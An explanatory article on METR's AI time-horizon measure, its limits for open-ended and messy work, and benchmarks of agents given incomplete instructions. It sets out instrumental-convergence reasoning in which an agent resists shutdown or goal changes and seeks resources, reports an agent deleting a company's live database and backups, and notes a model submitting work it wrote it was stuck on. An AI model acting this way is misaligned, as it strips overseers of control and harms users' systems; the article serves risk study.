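# Open-ended goals and well-specified benchmark tasks in assessing the risk of autonomous AI

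## How time horizons are measured and what they are used for

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a competent professional four hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and plots leading models' time horizons against their release dates. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, no other chart of AI progress has caught as much public attention. METR has about 30 people and is funded mainly by private philanthropy. It accepts free computing credits from the big AI companies but no money.

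METR's tasks mostly come with a stated goal and a result that someone can check. An AI system acting on its own in the world would have neither, so it would have to pick its own subgoals, decide when it had finished, and cope with situations nobody had planned for. AI risk researchers disagree about whether time horizons miss this difference and whether it matters for the cases they fear most.

### Agents, autonomy and loss of control

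An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. A surrounding program, the scaffold, gives the model a task and a list of available actions, such as running a command or opening a file. The model writes an action, and the scaffold executes it and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next action. The loop continues until the model submits its work or uses up its budget. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe the abilities involved as planning, using tools and working autonomously toward goals over extended periods.

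Autonomy risk is the risk of serious harm from an AI system acting without human direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the paper that set out METR's method, gives as examples a system that develops chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by itself and one that replicates and adapts outside human control. It also notes that many leading developers have committed to basing their safeguards on measured capabilities. A bad measure could therefore lead them to choose the wrong safeguards.

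Loss of control is the extreme case, in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists among the group's aims an industry-wide assessment of near-term risk from loss of control and better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to it. Nobody can run loss of control as an experiment, so evaluators look for abilities that a system would need before it could happen.

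METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives an empirical reason for including task length among those abilities, which is that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. An agent that can only do ten-minute pieces of work needs a person to join them up, and that person is also a check on what the agent does. As the pieces get longer, the person steps in less often. Task length is therefore a plausible proxy for autonomy, provided the person who wrote the task did not already do the hard part.

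Measuring tasks by human working time also makes it possible to compare models from different years. Kwa and colleagues argued that ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly and share no common scale, so nobody could use them to meaningfully compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025. Human working time also tracks how difficult tasks are for models fairly well. Across the tasks they tested, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rate.

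### From a set of tasks to one number

The method starts with gradable tasks, which a program can score without human judgement. The 2025 paper used 170 of them from three collections. The shortest were 66 single steps of software work lasting one to 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks lasting one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning engineering problems lasting eight hours each. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes. Writing custom graphics-processor code to speed up a trading simulator, with a target of thirtyfold, takes about eight hours.

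Skilled people then make timed attempts at the tasks. METR collected over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. METR had no human times for 21 of the HCAST tasks and relied on researchers' estimates.

Next, the agents try each of the same tasks about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, this is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

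METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

- P(success) is the predicted chance that the agent completes the task.
- t is the task's length in human working time.
- h is the length at which the predicted chance is exactly 50%, which makes it the 50% time horizon.
- b is the slope, which sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer.

The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings from the task's length to the horizon. Using another base would only rescale b. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

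For a hypothetical agent with h = 240 minutes and b = 0.6, a one-hour task is two doublings below the 50% horizon. The exponent is therefore −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + 0.30), or 77%. The 80% horizon is the task length t at which P = 0.8. At that length, the exponential term equals 0.25, so b (log₂ h − log₂ t) = 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 240 minutes halved 2.31 times, or about 48 minutes.

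| Length of task for a human | Doublings below the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7.9 | 99% |
| 48 minutes | 2.3 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −2 | 23% |

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the fivefold gap in this example is realistic.

Because the fitted curve has only two parameters, failures on very short tasks can distort the horizon estimates. The curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, but models occasionally fail them, which makes the whole curve shallower. In a March 2026 post, METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved, and almost doubled its 80% horizon to over two hours. The same post reported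 a mistake in the fitting code. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In the last step, METR estimates the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double. Kwa and colleagues trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high together, and the slope hardly changes.

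### What the agent receives at the start

Tasks in the original suites are well specified. The agent gets written instructions, the files it needs, a computing environment and a scoring rule fixed in advance. *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus's sceptical commentary on the chart, describes one of the larger examples, in which the agent must write software that processes payments and catches duplicates arriving from different time zones in different currencies. Human experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average. The specification runs to 3,000 words, so someone had already decided what should count as a duplicate, and the experts' average does not include the time that took.

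The people whose times set the scale are also new to the particular project, though they know the field. On a small set of METR's internal coding jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A four-hour horizon therefore compares an agent with a capable newcomer, and an experienced insider might do the same job in much less time.

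### What the number does not mean

A time horizon is the amount of human labour, done in sequence, that an AI system can replace at a 50% success rate. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, listed common misreadings of the measure in a note that METR published in January 2026. The first is that it shows how long an AI can work alone. An agent usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a four-hour horizon does not measure what happens if somebody leaves the agent running for four hours, let alone four weeks.

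People also cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where errors are serious and hard to spot. The invented agent above would reach 99% only on tasks of a little over one minute. That figure would itself be an extrapolation, since Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that people can delegate. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more human time to fix.

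A time horizon also depends on the kind of work used to measure it. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Kwa says the suite also differs from real work in other ways, including that its tasks require little context, are clearly defined and lack what METR calls messiness. He is especially wary of horizons of months or years. Most projects of that length involve other people, and the suite he was describing had no tasks with any back-and-forth with a human. Kwa says the data cannot settle whether a model with a three-year horizon would match an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

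He still defended the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, which is a narrower claim than many readers have made for the chart.

### Uses, and the figures as of November 2026

Forecasters extend the trend line to guess when AI systems will manage month-long projects. Policymakers see the trend in official reviews. Bengio and colleagues cited the growth in task length in their October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back. Evaluators also use long tasks, though not always the horizon figure, to judge particular models before release. In September 2026, METR (2026) spent ten business days assessing whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, relying mainly on the model's performance on difficult, long-horizon tasks. METR did not assess whether the model was aligned, meaning that it would behave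 as its developers intend.

Such uses need a suite with tasks hard enough for current models, which has been difficult to provide. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a second version, TH1.1, with 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. Within weeks the suite was becoming too easy. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could set an upper bound on its ability.

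*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, introduced a new task suite, TH2. METR now reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. The 2025 paper reported a doubling time of 207 days, or about 3.4-fold growth in a year. That figure and the forecasts based on it are now out of date.

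The reliability of the new rate depends largely on the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from the end of November, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. An error that multiplies all the times equally would not affect the doubling time, but the reanalysis could not rule out that stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could produce an error that grows with task length and does affect it. METR's post of March 2026 adds that the longest time estimates in a noisy set are probably too high.

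Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. On Lee's figures, leading models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 (four minutes) and o1 in December 2024 (40 minutes). Recent doublings lie beyond that range, so its flatness does not explain them.

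According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the November update added some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. The update also covers work that calls for judgement, where models did noticeably worse than at coding.

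## Three meanings of "open-ended"

People call work open-ended for several reasons. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, goals change as people work, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is any good. An instruction can leave out part of what a person wants, or set an aim that can never be completed. An agent may also have no assigned aim and have to find something to do. These situations demand different things of an agent and raise different worries about autonomous AI.

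An underspecified task has an intended result that the instructions do not fully state. Suppose the owner of an online clothes shop tells an agent to put last winter's jackets on sale. She wants 20% off until the end of the month, with coats excluded, but doesn't say so. She knows the right answer, so the agent has to ask her or infer it from what it can find, such as last year's sale prices. A bug report that reads "export doesn't work" poses the same problem. Whoever filed it could explain which export failed and what it should have produced.

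An unbounded goal has no point of completion. If the owner asks the agent to make the shop earn as much as possible, no amount of profit finishes the job, and the agent has to decide how much is enough. The instruction can still be clear. "Maximise this account's balance" names one account and one number, which a program can read at any moment. Such goals are often also underspecified, because people rarely list the limits they take for granted. For example, the shop's owner presumably does not want the agent to sell her customers' addresses.

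A self-generated goal is one that the agent sets for itself. Suppose the owner goes travelling and tells the agent to do whatever it likes with the shop. She has no particular result in mind, so asking her would not help, and the agent has to choose what to pursue. It might run the shop for profit, give the stock away or rewrite every product description. Another agent with the same freedom might put a folder of files in date order and then stop. Its goal would be self-generated, but also fully specified and bounded.

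| Instruction | Does the person want something the words leave out? | Can the agent finish? | Who chooses the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Export doesn't work" | Yes | Yes | The person |
| "Maximise this account's balance" | Not about what to maximise | No | The person |
| "Do as you like" | No | Depends on what it picks | The agent |
| "Optimize system performance" | Yes | No | The person |

The last instruction comes from *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents clarify vague requests. *ClarEval* treats the instruction as the start of a conversation. The person might care about speed, memory or cost, and has not set a target for any of them. A reply such as "pages should load in under a second" would tell the agent which one matters and what the target is.

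METR sets human-level pass marks, which give a defined endpoint to tasks that might otherwise lack one. The time horizon therefore does not measure how well an agent judges when further improvement is no longer worth the effort.

### Choosing subgoals and choosing goals

An agent with a fixed goal still chooses many subgoals, which it adopts because it expects them to serve that goal. To raise the shop's profits, it might decide to take better photographs, find a cheaper courier or drop a product that customers keep returning. Long benchmark tasks test some of this. A task that takes a person eight hours comes with a goal but usually not with a list of every step, so an agent that completes it has chosen workable subgoals.

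"Open-ended" can also mean that the system chooses the goal itself. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on the motives of advanced AI, distinguishes subgoals from final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more, but it normally has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

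Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal, such as honouring its promises, so that others will trust it enough to make deals. It might change its goals because others have preferences about what those goals are, or because it already wants to become an agent with different values. It might also discard part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. In each case, the agent's existing goals give it the reason to change.

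People arguing about autonomy often confuse these choices. If one person says that AI agents only pursue what people ask of them, and another replies that an agent decided on its own to delete a database, both may be right, because the first is talking about final goals and the second is usually talking about a subgoal. An agent that never chooses a final goal can still be very good at choosing subgoals, and the subgoals it chooses can cause serious harm.

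### Unbounded goals and instrumental convergence

The best-known argument about harmful subgoals predates today's language-model agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that giving an AI system harmless goals does not guarantee that it will be harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These drives include protecting themselves, acquiring resources and using those resources efficiently.

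Bostrom developed the idea into what he called the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims improve an agent's chances across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The shop agent with orders to earn as much as possible illustrates the reasoning:

- If the owner switches the agent off, it can earn nothing more for the shop, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own survival.
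- If she changes its goal to giving clothes to charity, the shop will earn less, so by its present goal it has a reason to prevent the change.
- Better reasoning, information and technology would help it earn more.
- So would more money and computing power, which are useful for almost anything else as well.

The agent could do all of this without being hostile to the owner. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while that helped the calculation, then turn on them once it expected to compute more digits without them.

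An unbounded goal strengthens these reasons, because there is always more to gain. Bostrom thought an agent would place a very high value on improving its own intelligence if its final goals were "fairly unbounded" and it could become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

But a bounded goal does not entirely remove the problem. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and maximises expected utility (the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability). After making the paperclips, the agent can still keep checking its count and acquire more resources for further checks.

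Suppose the agent starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check halves that chance. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125. The gains shrink but never reach zero. If checking has no drawback and the agent has nothing better to do, it never stops. If each check is as bad for it as a 0.1-point loss in the probability of success, it stops after three, because the fourth would gain only about 0.06. The drawbacks of further checking therefore make the agent stop, and the number 32 has little to do with it.

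Bostrom qualified the thesis by noting that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to do it or that compete with others of similar power. He also warned that knowing an agent's instrumental reasons would not be enough to predict its specific actions.

Critics mainly dispute how strong a conclusion the reasoning supports. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the thesis, and that the leading defences do not establish it. He considers both an informal argument from misalignment and a set of mathematical theorems about power-seeking. In the shop example, a larger advertising budget would help with almost any plan for selling clothes, but it does not follow that the agent would do better by taking money the owner had refused it, let alone by disabling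 everyone who could switch it off.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much. An observer who doesn't know an agent's final goals cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, whether cash or access to the shop's customer list is more useful depends on what the agent wants to do. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which resembles Bostrom's special case of the first superintelligence. For weaker agents, instrumental convergence is a good reason to watch for hoarding and resistance to shutdown, but it gives no estimate of how often these behaviors would occur.

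Self-generated goals also matter for whether an AI system would act against its developers without being asked to. This could happen through instrumental convergence, in which developers set the final goal and the agent arrives at a hostile subgoal. An agent could also have a final goal that its developers never intended. In that case, more careful instructions would offer less protection, because the problem would not come from a gap in the instructions.

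Developers also cannot count on a capable system to arrive at benevolent goals by itself. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. The thesis does not establish which goals real systems will have, and neither do time horizons, which measure what an agent can do when it has a task.

### What agents do with incomplete instructions

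Underspecified tasks lead to harm when the agent misreads what the user wants. The shop agent might discount the entire stock while trying to run the sale its owner wanted. Researchers can study this with existing benchmarks by deleting information from a complete task and watching what the agent does.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to shorten each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software issues with tests for checking the repairs. The short versions kept specific terminology but dropped details, notably code snippets and error messages. Agents worked from the full issue, from the short version alone, or from the short version with a simulated user who had the full text and could answer questions.

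Most models rarely detected missing information. In one test, agents received either the full or the short version of an issue, along with a note that they could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the short issues and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full issues. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 81% of the short issues. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, Sonnet 4's misses fell to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good as Sonnet 4 at solving ordinary SWE-bench issues, never asked a question under any of the prompts. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked unnecessary questions on 95% of the full issues.

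The models were better at using answers than at noticing that they needed them. In a separate test where the prompt required them to ask questions, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full issues, while DeepSeek-v2 reached 59% of its own rate and Llama 54%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues caution that their simulated user may have been more cooperative than a real one. They also counted questions only in the first three turns of the detection test, so they would have missed questions from an agent that noticed the missing information later.

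A different scaffold can recover some of the loss. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used one agent to spot missing information and another to write the code. Their system solved 69.4% of underspecified SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also saved its questions for the harder issues.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to longer workflows, including office work and tasks that require several software tools. They removed details of the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context, then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing detail mattered. Running the agents is necessary because a deletion can produce a different but complete task. For example, cutting "between the age of 18 and 34" from a request to find users leaves a clear request to find all users,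 and no agent could tell that anything was missing.

On the tool-use tasks, a model succeeded if it passed at least once in three attempts. Pu and colleagues chose tasks that three reference models could all solve with full instructions, so those models started at 100%.

| Model | One detail removed | One removed, user available | Two removed | Two removed, user available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
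| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |

Access to a user helped more when two details were missing, probably because the user had more to supply. Vague wording could be worse than an omission, because a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong guess, whereas leaving the phrase out sometimes made them realise they had to ask.

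Agents did much worse when the gaps appeared only partway through the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. One database request is for "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Agents could question a simulated person, who gave useful answers only to questions about the planted gaps. On database tasks, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 over three attempts was 90.7% with full information and 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. On software tasks, no model passed more than 9.4%.

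The study's design accounts for much of these falls. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never passed without help, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If its chance of finding each gap were an independent 61%, it would find all the gaps in a four-gap task in about 14% of single attempts. The share of gaps found is therefore more informative than the pass rate, and no model found as many as 40% of the gaps in the software tasks.

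In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones, and it became better at both asking questions and completing tasks. Training on database work improved its questions on software work, and vice versa. The gap may therefore partly reflect what developers have trained agents to do, and it could narrow quickly. Claude Opus 5.5, which METR assessed in September 2026, is newer than any model in these tests.

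Recent benchmarks also test whether agents know when to stop asking questions. *CONTRA* (2026) tests agents on 419 underspecified programming tasks mixed with 80 fully specified ones, and needless questions lower an agent's precision score. *SWE-Clar* (2026) sets no limit on questions in its standard test. The agent interviews a simulated client, decides when it has learned enough, and then builds the software.

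None of these pass rates measures how much damage a wrong guess does. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company with a system that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. The instruction did not limit the agent to the staging copy.

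To study such errors, Ji and colleagues wrote 69 software-operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. They varied how clearly each instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Five agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold, attempted all 2,208 versions, with no human approving their actions. In 56 to 68% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

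Vague targets caused most of the problems. When the instruction named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. Agents acted about as often when the potential damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%).

How often agents asked the user a question depended on both the model and the scaffold. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 10.5% in the OpenCode scaffold. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's scaffold makes asking the user a more obvious option. The rates come from simplified systems without the approvals and background knowledge of a real workplace, so they do not predict how often such accidents happen in practice.

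## The view that the trend carries over to messy work

Agents do worse when their instructions leave things out, but they could still be improving just as fast at such work. METR uses "messiness" for features of real work that benchmark tasks tend to lack, such as unclear criteria for success, irreversible mistakes, scarce resources and other people. On one view, messiness shortens time horizons by some factor but doesn't change how fast they grow. Exponential progress would then reach messy work after a delay, and the chart would track growth in real autonomy even though its tasks are tidy. Kwa and colleagues claimed that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend predicted that in under a decade agents would be able to independently complete a large fraction of software tasks that take humans days or weeks.

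### Why a constant gap would matter little

Suppose horizons on clean tasks are k times longer than on messy ones, and both double every d months. Messy work is then log₂ k doublings behind:

delay = d × log₂ k

A tenfold gap between horizons on clean and messy tasks is 3.3 doublings. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons on messy tasks would reach today's level for clean tasks in a year. With a hundredfold gap, that would take two years. At the 207-day doubling time in the 2025 paper, the delays would be just under two years for a tenfold gap and just under four for a hundredfold gap.

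A difference in growth rates would matter far more than a difference in starting horizons. Kwa and colleagues started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, which gives 4.8 years until agents reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours). Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

One reason to expect similar growth rates is that the skills behind longer horizons look general. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and 32 by o1. The GPT-4 model got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in two. Recovering from mistakes should help an agent whether or not its task is well specified. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, said in *47*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), that models can answer exam questions that few people can, yet fail at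 fairly simple errands. He thinks task length may capture something closer to agency, because METR times people who already have the relevant expertise, though he was wary of over-claiming.

Horizons in two domains can also differ greatly in length but grow at similar rates. Horizons for operating a computer are far shorter than those for software, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that they were doubling about as fast and were roughly two years behind. METR concluded that even in domains where AI systems could replace people for only seconds or minutes, horizons might grow to days or weeks within five years.

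In half of its failed runs, o1 abandoned the task early, submitting an answer that was nonsensical or that it had not checked, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. Kwa and colleagues note that o1 was failing at harder tasks, which may explain the difference. Still, abandoning the task early was o1's most common way to fail, and an agent working on its own would need to know when it had finished.

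### The 16 factors

Kwa and colleagues list several systematic differences between their tasks and real work:

- A program scores every task, which limits the form an answer can take and tends to reduce the need for value judgements.
- No task involves interacting with other autonomous agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

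They also say that the tasks need less context than a typical job in the middle of a project, that none requires a mouse, and that the tasks underrepresent work demanding very high reliability.

To estimate how much such differences matter, they defined 16 messiness factors. They chose features they expected to make real work systematically harder than their tasks and to affect agents' performance. The paper lists the factors individually, and the grouping below is only for convenience.

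| Group | Factor | A task gets a point if |
|---|---|---|
| Judging success | Not purely automatic scoring | A program alone does not settle the score |
| | Implicit generalisability | An answer could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| | Non-explicit scoring | Hidden scoring criteria leave the agent unsure what to do |
| | No verification provided | The agent has no ready way to check its answer or score |
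| Mistakes and resources | Limited resource | Success depends on something the agent can't easily replenish, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| | Not easily resettable | The agent would struggle to return to the starting state |
| | Irreversible mistakes | A weaker professional would have over a 20% chance of permanently lowering their achievable score in the first half of the work |
| Surroundings | Dynamic environment | Important things change even if the agent does nothing |
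| | Difficult counterfactuals | The agent can't easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect |
| | Exploited weaknesses | An opponent takes advantage of poor play |
| | Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate with others live or manage several processes at once |
| Realism and novelty | Real-life source | The task represents or comes from a real problem, and nobody has cut it down to an easier part |
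| | Information seeking | The agent must find out things it would not already know |
| | Novel situation | An unusual constraint is a major source of difficulty |
| Changing itself | Self-modification | The agent must alter itself or the code it acts through, or build itself a new tool |
| | Self-improvement | The agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |

Kwa and colleagues illustrate implicit generalisability with a task to train a good small model, with stated targets for accuracy. A model could meet every target and still take a minute to produce each fragment of a word, which would make it useless in practice.

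Two contractors and one researcher at METR marked each factor as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, so a need for permanent self-improvement counts the same as the lack of an answer checker. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

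### Lower success, similar improvement

For each HCAST task, Kwa and colleagues compared the agents' success rate with the rate predicted from the task's length. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by roughly 8.1%, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain (R² = 0.251). The paper defines the comparison as a difference in one place and as a ratio in another, so the 8.1% could mean 8.1 percentage points or 8.1% of the predicted rate.

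If the effect of messiness is measured in percentage points, it can be roughly converted into a delay. METR puts the typical slope of an agent's success curve at about 0.6, so near 50% success, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by about 15 points. One extra point of messiness therefore has the same effect as slightly more than half a doubling. Going from the average task to a research paper would be equivalent to three to six doublings, which shortens the horizon by a factor of about 9 to 80. At the current doubling time, that is a delay of 11 to 23 months. The calculation assumes that the relationship holds well beyond the messiest task in the data, and that the growth rate is the same.

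Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group to compare how fast AI performance improved on each. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Success rates were lower in the messier group throughout, but they found no evidence that progress on messier tasks had plateaued or was much slower.

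The effect of messiness could be larger or smaller than estimated. Messier tasks tended to be longer, and the suite had very few short, messy ones, so the effects of messiness and length are hard to separate. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose messiness factors partly because those factors seemed to trouble the models of the time. This could exaggerate the effect, and they expected adjustments based on it to work less well for models released much later.

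Features that make a task messy for people do not always make it harder for agents. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of files. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and no longer named the report that held the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", failed to find it because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without a name to search for, it searched more widely.

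Other kinds of messiness were harder for every model tested. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when each probe carried a penalty. Agents also rarely looked for information until something went wrong. In a task with documentation for a programming interface, they typically guessed the commands and read the documentation only after an error.

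### Issues from METR's own code

Kwa and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 as agents on real work, using five recent issues from an internal METR repository, one of which they split in two. They did not require answers that a program could check. The repository's maintainers reviewed each solution as they would a colleague's proposed change and gave it 1 if they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

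Outside contractors attempted four of the resulting six tasks:

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash when saving a plot | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.875 |
| Missing weights in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| One part of the split issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 0.85 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0 |

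The contractors took between 5.5 and 18.6 times as long as the maintainers. The 5.5 figure is probably too low, because that contractor's solution still needed changes before anyone could use it.

The contractors' times also predict o1's results much better than the maintainers' times do. With a 39-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, o1 should succeed on these four tasks about 80% of the time if the maintainers' times are used, and about 33% if the contractors' are. The model's average score was 43%. The comparison is rough because the scores include partial credit and there are only four tasks. All three models scored zero on the two tasks that no contractor attempted.

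METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its time-horizon measurements, advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

But although agents and newcomers succeed at similar rates, they fail for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools, and one asked "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data). The agents knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer under five minutes, but no agent fully managed it in about 30 attempts.

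If knowing a project also gives a constant advantage, a factor of 5 to 18 amounts to 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the current rate. That delay would add to the one for messiness if the two gaps are separate. But the factor may shrink as tasks get longer. A newcomer making a five-minute fix spends most of the time getting oriented, while a week of orientation adds proportionally much less to a six-month project. METR's four pairs of times are too few to check this.

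### How far the similar trends reach

The messier group of tasks was still fairly clean. No task in it scored above 8 for messiness, so all of them fell below the range Kwa and colleagues give for a research paper. Rein told Filan that the ratings are subjective and that one of his colleagues would call none of the tasks messy, because a program scores them and the instructions specify what to do. Rein added that much of the difficulty of real work is deciding what to do. By the colleague's standard, the study compared two groups of clean tasks, so similar trends are unsurprising.

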